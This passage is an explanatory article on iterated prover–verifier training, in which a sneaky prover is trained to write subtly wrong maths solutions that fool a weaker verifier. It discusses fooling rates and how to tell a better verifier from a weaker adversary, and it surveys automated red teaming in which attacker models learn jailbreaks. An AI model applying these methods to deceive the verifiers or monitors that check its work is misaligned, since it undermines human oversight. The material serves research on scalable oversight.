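# Telling a Better Verifier from a Weaker Adversary in Iterated Prover–Verifier Training

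## How iterated prover–verifier training works

In prover–verifier training, one model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and another, the verifier, learns to score them for correctness. The prover learns to write solutions that score highly. Researchers study the method because it might let a weak but trusted system check the work of a stronger, untrusted one. In the iterated version, training alternates between the two models over several rounds, and wrong solutions that got past the verifier in one round become part of its training data in the next.

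The idea comes from interactive proofs in the theory of computation, where a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that may be lying. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to neural networks. In one of the paper's tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only a portion of the grid. The prover saw the whole grid, sent the verifier a message, and earned reward whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the grid had no blue plus. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one, and the coordinates of the most convincing patch if there was not. The verifier could not search the whole grid, but it could check the location the prover sent, and it accepted only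 real pluses.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the same idea to large language models at OpenAI. They started from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to grade-school maths problems, it solved more of them, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

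A small verifier stands in for a hurried human reader, because a person can probably confirm a solution that a much less capable model can confirm. Kirchner and colleagues took both models from the GPT-4 family and, in their main runs, used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation used in initial training). Verifiers with between roughly a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute produced similar training dynamics. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and left the provers weak. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself, though the researchers could not rule out badly chosen training settings.

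The prover plays two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover supplies the verifier with hard negative examples. Without them, training would do little to teach the verifier to check solutions, and Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive afterwards.

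Success requires both completeness and soundness. Completeness is how reliably the verifier accepts correct solutions from the helpful prover. Soundness is how reliably it rejects wrong solutions from any prover in a stated class. Neither measure means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness and no soundness. Kirchner and colleagues' strict definitions require the helpful prover to be correct and accepted on every problem, and the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the same model family. They do not expect neural networks to meet that standard, so in their experiments they settle for a helpful prover that usually passes and a verifier that makes few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks. Soundness is still a claim about the whole class of provers, including ones that nobody has trained.

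### One round of the 2024 algorithm

Kirchner and colleagues trained the models on grade-school maths problems with known answers, plus about 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT. A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning is muddled and the answer is right by luck. The researchers gave half of the problems to the verifier and half to the prover, so that the two models never train on the same problem.

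Each round begins with the verifier. Write V(x, z) for the score that the verifier gives to solution z of problem x. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, and when one of them, z⁺, is correct and the other, z⁻, is wrong, its loss is

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the correct solution pulls ahead of the wrong one. Because only the difference counts, adding the same constant to every score for a problem would change nothing, so the researchers add a small penalty on V² that keeps the scores centred near zero.

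In round 0, the verifier trains only on solutions from the base prover, before any reinforcement learning. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace part of that set. Each earlier round contributes an equal share, and half of each prover's solutions are correct and half are wrong. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same from round to round. The old provers stay in the mixture so that the verifier keeps seeing tricks from every round, not only the latest.

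Balancing correct and wrong solutions still leaves the verifier a shortcut. Training pushes the helpful prover towards correct answers and the sneaky prover towards wrong ones, so knowing which role wrote a solution is a strong clue to whether it is correct. If the two roles develop different writing styles, the verifier can learn the style and ignore the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. By the end of the first round it separated the two almost perfectly, but in the last round it stayed near chance throughout. They suspect that solutions as easy to tell apart as those in the first round do little to make the verifier more robust.

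The next step trains the prover, a single language model that plays both roles. Its prompt specifies which role applies, and the sneaky prompt instructs it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. For each problem, the algorithm picks a role at random, the model writes a batch of solutions, and a standard reinforcement-learning method (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model towards the solutions that earned more reward. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

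The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer fits the role. A correct answer fits the helpful role and a wrong answer fits the sneaky role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch, where a batch is the solutions the model wrote for the same problem in the same role. The main reward is as follows.

| | Score above the batch average (V′ > 0) | Score at or below the average |
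|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the role | +V′ | −1 |
| Answer does not fit the role | −V′ | −1 |

Suppose the model, in the sneaky role, writes four solutions with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −4, which average zero. The first has a wrong answer and earns +3. The second has a correct answer, so it earns −1. The other two earn −1 whatever their answers, because the verifier did not find them convincing enough. The flat −1 departs from the theory behind the algorithm, which requires any solution that fits its role to earn more than any solution that does not. Kirchner and colleagues made this change to put convincingness ahead of role, and found that this reward worked best for legibility. They also tried a simpler reward that pays the raw score V if the answer fits the role and −2 if it does not. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

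Because the batch average is subtracted from each score, the rewards would not change if every score in a batch rose by five points. The prover's average reward is therefore a poor measure of how convincing its wrong solutions are in absolute terms. Measuring that requires looking at the verifier's scores directly.

In the main runs, prover training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. In some other runs, it stops after a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps. The algorithm then samples new solutions from the provers, adds them to the verifier's data mixture and starts the next round. Neither model carries its weights over, so only the data mixture changes between rounds. According to OpenAI, the intended effect is that a trick that worked in one round no longer convinces the next verifier, so the prover has to look for another.

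Later work has changed parts of this loop. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use a separate fixed model to solve the problems and train only a translator that rewrites the solutions in checkable form. They give the sneaky version of the translator the true answer so it doesn't have to work out which answer to avoid. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the two roles to a system where one agent searches for evidence and another answers from it, but approximates the sneaky agent by adding noise to the evidence instead of training an adversary.

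### From scores to a fooling rate

The verifier outputs a score, so we need a threshold τ to decide which solutions it accepts, namely those with V(x, z) ≥ τ. A higher threshold improves soundness but lowers completeness. Kirchner and colleagues mostly compare average scores, as in their stopping rule, but measuring how often deception succeeds requires a threshold. A reasonable method is to choose τ so that the verifier accepts a fixed share, say 90%, of fresh correct solutions from the helpful prover. The threshold has to be reset every round because each verifier is trained anew and has its own scale. A score of 0.5 might be lenient in round 1 and strict in round 4.

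With a threshold in place, two rates describe how often wrong solutions get through. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The fooling rate is the share of problems on which the sneaky prover gives a wrong solution and the verifier accepts it. They differ because the sneaky prover sometimes gives the right answer by mistake:

fooling rate = (share of problems with a wrong solution) × (false-acceptance rate).

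If the sneaky prover attempts 1,000 problems, answers 800 of them wrongly and gets 80 of those wrong answers accepted, the false-acceptance rate is 10% and the fooling rate is 8%.

The two nearly coincide when the prover always argues for a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests this case on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The prover knew the correct answer and defended a wrong one. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the figure rose to 18 of 198, or 9.1%. These rates apply to two particular strategies, as the paper points out, and do not bound what a prover that adapts to the verifier could achieve. A false-acceptance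 rate describes a verifier's performance against a particular source of wrong solutions, whereas soundness covers every source in the class.

### The idealised result

The theory closes this gap by assuming an ideal adversary. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers then respond optimally, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness are perfect. Real training only approximates the optimal response, which is why a better verifier can be hard to tell from a weaker adversary.

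The proof depends on the sneaky prover responding optimally. If the verifier gives a score above zero to some wrong solution, an optimal sneaky prover would switch to that solution and collect more reward, so the players were not in equilibrium. But if the sneaky prover is merely good and never finds that solution, the verifier keeps the flaw even though it makes no errors on anything it sees and neither player has an obvious way to do better.

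Each round of the 2024 algorithm fixes a verifier and then trains a prover against it, following the order of moves in the theorem. Anil and colleagues showed that if the prover moves first, its best policy is to send messages that carry no information about the right answer. But the theorem also lets the prover be any function from problems to solutions, and a language model after a few thousand training steps is far from that. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of reaching the equilibrium efficiently and aim for an approximate, local one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied games in which the verifier can also send messages. They proved that, even in the ideal case, the match between equilibria and valid proof systems in the original one-message game can fail once the models have a wider choice of strategies than Anil and colleagues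 allowed.

Anil and colleagues had already warned that the verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure, because the dynamics of the game can produce high accuracy without any real checking. The fooling rate comes from the same game. By OpenAI's account, training ends once the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier, so a low fooling rate is both the sign of success and the signal to stop. But the rate is measured against one sneaky prover with a limited training budget, and that prover may have become a worse adversary. If the fooling rate falls from 30% in round 1 to 5% in round 4, the cause could be a better verifier or a weaker prover.

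## What a falling success rate for the sneaky prover can mean

The fooling rate F(P, V) depends on both the sneaky prover P and the verifier V. Four rounds of training give F(P₁, V₁), F(P₂, V₂), F(P₃, V₃) and F(P₄, V₄), and both models change between rounds. To find out which model caused a fall in the rate, we need to know how one would have done if the other had stayed the same.

A verifier has improved if, with completeness held fixed, the highest false-acceptance rate that attackers of a stated class and training budget can reach has fallen. To test for this, we can run the new verifier V₄ against both the old attacker P₁ and the best attacker available. Testing against P₁ alone is not enough, because V₄ trained on P₁'s solutions and may have learned to reject little else.

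Adversary degradation is a fall in the sneaky prover's ability to fool a fixed verifier. Running the new attacker P₄ against the old verifier V₁ tests for this. If P₄ fools V₁ less often than P₁ did, it is probably a weaker adversary, although P₄ was trained against V₄ and some of its attacks may not suit V₁. Verifier improvement and adversary degradation can both occur in one training run, each causing part of the fall in success rate.

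### Five ways to fall from 45% to 18%

Suppose that in round 1 the sneaky prover answers 90% of problems wrongly and the verifier accepts half of those wrong solutions. Then

fooling rate = P(wrong) × P(accepted given wrong) = 90% × 50% = 45%.

In this invented example, the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from the helpful prover, and by round 4 the fooling rate has dropped to 18%. A sneaky prover that is wrong 90% of the time is realistic, since Kirchner and colleagues counted the training steps theirs needed before its accuracy fell below 10%. At least five changes would produce the drop in the fooling rate.

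| What changed | Problems answered wrongly | Wrong solutions accepted | Fooling rate | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (round 1) | 90% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| The verifier catches more errors | 90% | 20% | 18% | 95% |
| The prover often answers correctly | 36% | 50% | 18% | 95% |
| The verifier turns strict | 90% | 20% | 18% | 60% |
| The prover's errors become blatant | 90% | 20% | 18% | 95% |
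| The verifier learns the prover's style | 90% | 20% | 18% | 95% |

Researchers who log only the fooling rate would see the same fall in every case. If they also log how often the sneaky prover is wrong and how often the verifier accepts correct solutions, they can tell when the prover is answering correctly and when the verifier has become strict. The other three rows are identical in every column, so these measurements can't distinguish them.

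### Cases that the logged rates expose

The researchers can easily detect a drop in wrong answers from 90% to 36% because they know the right answers. The verifier still accepts half of the wrong solutions it receives, so it has not improved against this prover.

The verifier may still have contributed to the drop. Under the main reward in the 2024 algorithm, suppose that every correct solution in a sneaky batch scores slightly above the batch average and every wrong one scores below it. The correct solutions then earn −V′, which is a smaller loss than the −1 for wrong ones if they score less than one point above average. The sneaky prover does better by answering correctly, so a verifier that ranks solutions well can lead it to stop writing wrong solutions.

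Broken output also lowers the fooling rate. In the deceptive-prover test in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, three of the 198 runs with the simpler strategy and one of the 198 with the more elaborate one ended because the software could not read the prover's responses. The protocol counted these runs as rejections. Leaving them out would barely change the results, but a prover that often produced unreadable responses would make any verifier look good.

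A verifier that turns strict is harder to judge at a glance, because it really does catch more wrong solutions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Treat a wrong solution as the signal. A hit is then the rejection of a wrong solution, and a false alarm is the rejection of a correct one. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas

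d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart correct and wrong solutions look to the verifier. The criterion, c, measures where the verifier draws the line, and with rejection as the positive response a lower c means a verifier quicker to reject.

In round 1 of the example, H is 50% and FA is 5%, so d′ is 1.64. If the verifier then catches more errors and still accepts 95% of correct solutions, d′ rises to 2.49. If it instead becomes strict, H is 80% and FA is 40%, and d′ falls to 1.09. The strict verifier is therefore worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, although its false-acceptance rate fell from 50% to 20%. With a stricter threshold but the same sensitivity as in round 1, it would accept about 79% of correct solutions instead of 60%.

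Resetting the threshold each round exposes this. If we moved the strict verifier's threshold back until it accepted 95% of correct solutions, then by the same formulas it would accept about 71% of wrong ones, compared with 50% in round 1. The fooling rate would be 64%.

These formulas assume that the verifier's scores for correct and wrong solutions follow normal curves of equal width, which may not be true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal widths. It also describes an alternative, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't assume any shape for the score distributions. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it is easy to compute when the verifier outputs scores.

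Language models can become stricter without any change in what they are judging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see the evidence of the violation, but the researchers varied the written account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation, from none to a long one that claimed to have double-checked the requirement in question.

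The reviewers caught 99% to 100% of the errors regardless of the account. But as the account grew more detailed, the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two of the five models, both from Anthropic, barely changed.

Chen and colleagues did not train their reviewers against an adversary, and they deliberately used errors that were easy to find, so the effect may differ in size in prover–verifier training. But the style of solutions changes between rounds of that training, and a verifier could become more suspicious of the new style without getting better at maths.

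### Cases that look identical in the log

Two wrong solutions in the 2024 paper, both scored highly by the verifier, show how much errors can differ in subtlety. Early in round 1, the sneaky prover is asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after someone sells 60% of them, and it discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade". Late in round 3, it correctly adds up 1,150 square feet of wall, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875. It rounds up to four gallons and gets a cost of $100 for each of two flatmates instead of $75. The errors in that experiment grew subtler over the rounds, but in another run they might become more obvious.

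The logged rates don't reveal such a change because the false-acceptance rate is an average over subtle and blatant wrong solutions, weighted by how many of each the prover writes.

| What changed | Share of errors that are subtle | Subtle errors accepted | Blatant errors accepted | All wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (round 1) | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| The verifier catches more errors | 80% | 22.5% | 10% | 20% |
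| The prover's errors become blatant | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the verifier has not changed. It still accepts 60% of subtle errors, but the prover now writes few of them. The log contains only the right-hand column, because the grading program checks whether a solution is wrong but not how hard the mistake is to spot. Completeness doesn't help distinguish a better verifier from a weaker prover, because it depends only on correct solutions. The area under the ROC curve and d′ don't help either, because both use the same wrong solutions and rise when those get easier to reject.

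The two counterfactual tests separate these cases. Running the round 1 prover against the round 4 verifier gives a fooling rate of 18% if the verifier has learned to catch subtle errors and 45% if it has not changed. Running the round 4 prover against the round 1 verifier gives 45% in the first case and 18% in the second.

In practice, it makes a large difference which model wrote a wrong solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models to solve more than 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and to check solutions to them. It measured each model's strength by the share of problems the model solved.

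A given checker caught substantially fewer of the errors when a stronger model wrote the solutions, but it accepted only slightly more of the correct solutions. Checkers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, though difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. A harder set of test problems could therefore make a verifier look stricter than it is.

The models in that study made ordinary mistakes and were not trying to deceive, but the result still shows that a false-acceptance rate can change a lot while the verifier stays the same. A sneaky prover that lost some of its mathematical ability would probably write errors more like a weak model's, and that alone would lower the fooling rate.

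The sneaky prover's success rate can also fall because the verifier has learned a prover's style, and the log looks the same as if the verifier had improved. Every round's prover starts from the same initial weights and receives the same instructions, so it may develop the same habits as earlier provers, such as a particular layout or turn of phrase. A verifier that recognizes those habits can reject the sneaky solutions without checking any arithmetic. The verifier could have done this early in the 2024 experiment, when the helpful and sneaky roles were still easy to tell apart.

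This verifier would also pass the test against the old attacker, because it learned the habits from that attacker's solutions. It would fail against a new attacker with different habits. This is why verifier improvement is defined against the best available attacker, not attackers the verifier has already faced.

Software that grades short written answers has a related weakness. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that a grader trained on known tricks for gaining undeserved marks handled those tricks notably better than ones it had not seen. Training on tricks that had often fooled the grader also improved it more than training on tricks that had rarely worked. If the same holds in prover–verifier training, a degraded sneaky prover also harms the next verifier, because its unconvincing solutions go into the next round's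 training data.

### The Red Queen effect

Researchers in evolutionary computing met this problem decades earlier. In competitive coevolution, they evolve two populations against each other, such as simulated predators and prey, and score each individual by its results against the other population. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that groups of species do not become less likely to go extinct as they evolve. He suggested that each species' gains make life harder for the species around it, and named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

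Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller applied the name "Red Queen" to simulations in a 1995 paper on measuring progress in coevolution. Scores over time are a poor measure of that progress because the opponents change too. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of such scores "effectively meaningless" because an observer cannot tell from them whether a system is progressing, drifting at random or cycling.

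In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack use a table with one population's generations as rows and the other's as columns. The scores recorded during evolution lie on the diagonal, and two entries are comparable only if they share a row or a column. The fooling rates from successive rounds also lie on a diagonal, so they are not directly comparable, but later rounds of testing can fill in the rest of the table.

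Simione and Nolfi (2019) note in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that a population's score can rise because it improved or because its opponents got worse. A score can also stay flat because neither side changed or because both improved at the same rate.

Their own experiment shows that a score can also fall when a player improves but its opponent improves more. They evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, scoring predators on how quickly they caught their prey. The prey's score rose and the predators' score fell. By the end, predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation, but the same predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Later predators also did better than their ancestors against the final generation of prey, with significant gains up to about generation 80,000.

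A sneaky prover's fooling rate may fall even as its solutions grow more deceptive, if the verifier improves faster. The rate can therefore fall whether the prover has become weaker, stayed the same or become stronger.

Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against past opponents, and global progress, against opponents never met before. The fooling rate measures local progress, whereas soundness must also hold against opponents the verifier has never met. The ordinary coevolutionary algorithm they ran for comparison produced neither historical nor global progress over the same 150,000 generations.

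Programs evolved by a language model can also beat their current opponents without doing well against others. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game where programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each round, the model evolved a new program to compete with earlier ones. The resulting programs were overfitted to those opponents, and any single one beat only about 28% of programs written by people.

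Unlike most coevolution, prover–verifier training uses problems with known answers, so researchers can measure, without relying on either model, how often the prover is wrong and how often the verifier accepts correct work. But they have no equally independent measure of how deceptive a wrong solution is.

### Which attackers count

Whether a verifier has improved depends on the class of attackers and the training budget chosen for the comparison. One view is that only provers from the same model family as the sneaky prover, with the same training budget, matter.

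The 2024 paper supports part of this view, since its strict definition of soundness covers a single model family. Kirchner and colleagues ask whether one system can trust another with a particular size, architecture and training algorithms. A verifier that will check answers from one family needs to withstand only that family. Cryptographers accept a similar limit when they design protocols to be secure only against attackers with bounded computing power.

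The formal definition, however, covers every prover in the family, no matter how long it has trained. Only the experiments set a training budget, using attacks "produced through limited amounts of optimization". The researchers chose attacks that stay fairly close to honest solutions because they mainly wanted the verifier to catch small errors that invalidate a conclusion.

The sneaky prover trains for a few thousand steps against each verifier. A developer who uses the verifier's score as a reward might train a model for deployment against it for much longer, and that model could learn to exploit the verifier without any instruction to deceive.

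In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues did not assign the prover a helpful or sneaky role and rewarded it based only on the verifier's score. They trained it in each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. By then, it was getting high scores for wrong solutions.

Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally made it last longer in the next round. Some verifiers eventually withstood the full 8,000 steps, which the paper calls perfect robustness, but nobody knows whether they would have withstood 80,000.

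Pressure can come from selection as well as training. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions, and a system writes ten wrong solutions to each problem and submits the one the verifier scores highest. If the attempts were independent, the verifier would accept at least one on about 89% of problems. Real attempts at the same problem resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%. The verifier's false-acceptance rate therefore depends on how many attempts the system makes.

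One argument for the narrower view is that the sneaky prover may be a harsher test than a deployed model, which usually earns reward for correct answers too and isn't told to include a subtle flaw. But it may be a milder test if the deployed model is trained harder. Restricting the class of provers to one model family is reasonable when the verifier will only ever check that family. Restricting the training budget to the sneaky prover's is harder to justify, because the developer decides how hard to train a deployed model and has no reason to stop at the same point.

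Whatever number of training steps researchers choose for the sneaky prover, a fall in its fooling rate is informative only if that number is the same in every round, as it was in some of the 2024 runs. The main 2024 runs instead ended each round when the sneaky prover's scores caught up with the helpful prover's. Under that rule, the fooling rate at the end of each round stays high almost by construction, and a tougher verifier makes the round longer.

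## How a sneaky prover gets weaker during training

A sneaky prover can get weaker for several reasons, and most of them leave signs other than a change in the fooling rate. Much of the recent evidence comes from automated red teaming, in which an attacker language model learns to write prompts that make a defender model produce harmful text. The attacker corresponds to the sneaky prover and the defender to the verifier. The match is imperfect because a defender replies to an attack, while a verifier grades the prover's output, but in both settings one model is rewarded for getting past another that is being trained to stop it.

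### Stopping too soon

In each round of the 2024 experiment, the verifier gave the sneaky prover's wrong solutions steadily higher scores as training went on, so a prover stopped halfway would have been a weaker adversary against the same verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also found that the prover's accuracy took more steps to fall below 10% in later rounds. If they had ended every round after a short, fixed number of steps, the later provers would still have been answering many problems correctly, which would have lowered the fooling rate no matter how the verifier treated wrong answers.

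A training budget includes more than the number of steps. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a much smaller defender. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a separate classifier judged whether each attack had worked, and the attacker received one update. After every second iteration, the defender trained on the successful attacks.

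A second run halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and changed nothing else. After 12 iterations, 50% of the first attacker's attacks succeeded against the original, untrained defender, compared with 16% for the half-rate attacker. After 24 iterations, the figures were 84% and 53%. Tava ran each version only once, so the exact gap may be partly due to chance, but the half-rate attacker was far weaker after the same number of updates.

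An undertrained prover's scores are usually still rising when the round ends. A flat curve doesn't guarantee that the prover has trained enough, though, because scores also level off when the prover has nothing left to learn from.

### When nearly every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning works by comparison. It makes the outputs that earned more reward likelier and the rest less likely, so if every output earns the same, the comparison has no content. Tava's attacker received a reward rᵢ of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and the training algorithm converted the rewards for the 16 attacks on one request into

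Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η),

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is its standard deviation and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When all 16 attacks fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing.

If each attack succeeded independently with probability p, the share of such uninformative groups would be (1 − p)¹⁶ + p¹⁶, where the second term counts the groups in which every attack succeeds. That share would be about 3% at a success rate of 20%, 44% at 5%, and 85% at 1%. A defender that pushes the success rate from 5% to 1% therefore also removes most of the attacker's remaining training signal.

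Researchers in coevolution call this disengagement. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on competing populations in computer simulations, defines it as the point where one population beats the other so thoroughly that selection no longer favors any individual over another. Both populations then change at random, and harmful mutations accumulate.

Cartlidge demonstrated this with a game simple enough that each side's true quality can be measured. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, and in a contest between two strings, the one with more 1s wins. One population, the parasites, had an advantage because 75% of its mutations produced a 1, compared with 50% for the other population, the hosts.

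In a typical run, the parasites pulled so far ahead that they won every contest. The hosts then drifted back to about 50 ones per string, which is what random mutation alone would give them. The parasites' true quality drifted down too, to about 75 ones, while their scores against the hosts stayed perfect. When 90% of the parasites' mutations produced a 1, the populations separated within 50 generations and stayed apart.

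The remedy that Cartlidge tested was to reward parasites for not winning too much. A parasite with score x, measured relative to the best parasite of its generation, had the fitness

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

which peaks at x = λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that won three-quarters as often as the best one had a fitness of 1, and the best one had 0.89. Both populations then stayed in contact and improved for the whole run. In the run with the larger advantage, introducing the rule after the populations had separated made no difference, so it could prevent disengagement but not reverse it.

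An evolving population keeps mutating when selection stops, but a language model's weights do not change at random when the reward carries no information. The 2024 algorithm also includes a small penalty that pulls the prover towards its starting point. A disengaged sneaky prover would therefore probably stay close to the base model, which has not been trained to fool anyone.

The reward in that algorithm gives some protection because it depends on the verifier's numerical score, not only on whether the verifier accepted the solution. Even among solutions far below the acceptance threshold, some score higher than others. But suppose the verifier has become so good that four wrong solutions score −6.02, −6.00, −5.99 and −5.99. Their average is −6.00, so the last two earn +0.01 each and the first two earn −1 each. A difference of 0.01 in the verifier's score, which may come only from the choice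 of words, now changes the reward by 1.01. If one of the last two solutions had been correct, it would have earned −0.01 instead of +0.01, so the reward also barely favours wrong answers over right ones.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft observed disengagement in language models (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). They usually train the attacker alone first, against a fixed defender, before training the two together. When they skipped this stage, the defender dominated, because fending off weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

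Despite that dominance, the finished defenders whose opponents had skipped the first stage were more vulnerable to outside attacks. Attacks succeeded more often against them on all four collections the researchers tested. With the stage skipped, the average success rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to slip past a model's safety training, and from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Each average covers three training runs, and the WildJailbreak results varied widely between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

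Researchers can detect disengagement by logging how much rewards differ within each batch and how far the prover has moved from the base model. Both should be small when the prover has stopped learning. A sneaky prover that learned and then lost to a better verifier will have moved far from the base model.

### Collapse onto a few tricks

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a model writes. Once one kind of attack starts to work, training makes it more common, and other kinds become too rare for the attacker to improve. Tava measured this by converting each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and taking the average distance between attacks on the same request. A diversity of 1 in the table means the attacks were as spread out as before training.

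| | Defender trains too | Defender frozen | Defender trains, attacker at half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful attacks after 12 iterations | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 iterations | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks became less varied sooner when the defender was frozen, so this narrowing did not depend on the defender's training. The more likely cause is the reward, which counted only success. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack that resembled an earlier success on the same request was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to work than one that resembled an earlier failure. Training on the successes therefore made the attacks less and less varied. In the last four iterations with a training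 defender, between 83% and 88% of the attacks opened with the same four words.

Tava does not claim to have proved this mechanism, which would take an experiment that changes the reward. Runs also differ a good deal early on. The runs where the defender trained and those where it was frozen had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their diversity had already diverged by then. Part of the measured fall in diversity comes from the attacks growing longer.

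Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that an attacker's tactics stay more varied when it trains alongside a defender. They used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone relied mainly on one tactic, while the one trained with a defender spread its attacks more evenly, with no tactic making up more than 30% of them.

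Tava's results are consistent with this for the first 12 iterations, after which the advantage disappears. The two studies used different training algorithms, and Tava's defender took only about a dozen small optimisation steps at a time, so a defender that learned faster might have kept the attacker varied for longer. Training the defender may delay collapse without reliably preventing it.

Training against several defenders at once seems to help more. In preliminary experiments, *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, trained its attacker against a single defender. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, the attacker learned to probe for each one's weaknesses instead of settling on a single attack that worked on all of them. In prover–verifier training, the sneaky prover normally faces only one verifier per round.

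A sneaky prover that relies on one trick can still be strong. Tava's attackers, for example, became more successful as they became more alike. The prover weakens once the verifier has trained on that trick and can reject it immediately, perhaps from its first four words. A verifier that has seen only one kind of error will probably miss others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this happened to their defenders, which remained vulnerable to a set of jailbreak prompts in an unfamiliar style. Those prompts succeeded 24% to 26% of the time, compared with 39% before training and 10% for a defender trained with a rival method.

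Standard measures of variety can miss the collapse. Tava also compared attacks by the three-word sequences they shared, and they looked as varied as ever, because two attacks can follow the same plan in different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports the same failure in training where one model writes problems and another solves them. The problems stopped becoming functionally different early in training, but vocabulary measures did not show it.

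Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's choice of each next word is, has the same limitation. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried one method that kept the attacker's entropy stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy did not change. A second method, which rewarded entropy directly, increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. A steady entropy curve therefore does not rule out collapse, so researchers need to sort solutions by the kind of error they contain. In grade-school maths, they could count how many wrong solutions misread the question, misuse a unit or make a single calculation error.

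### Two roles in one network

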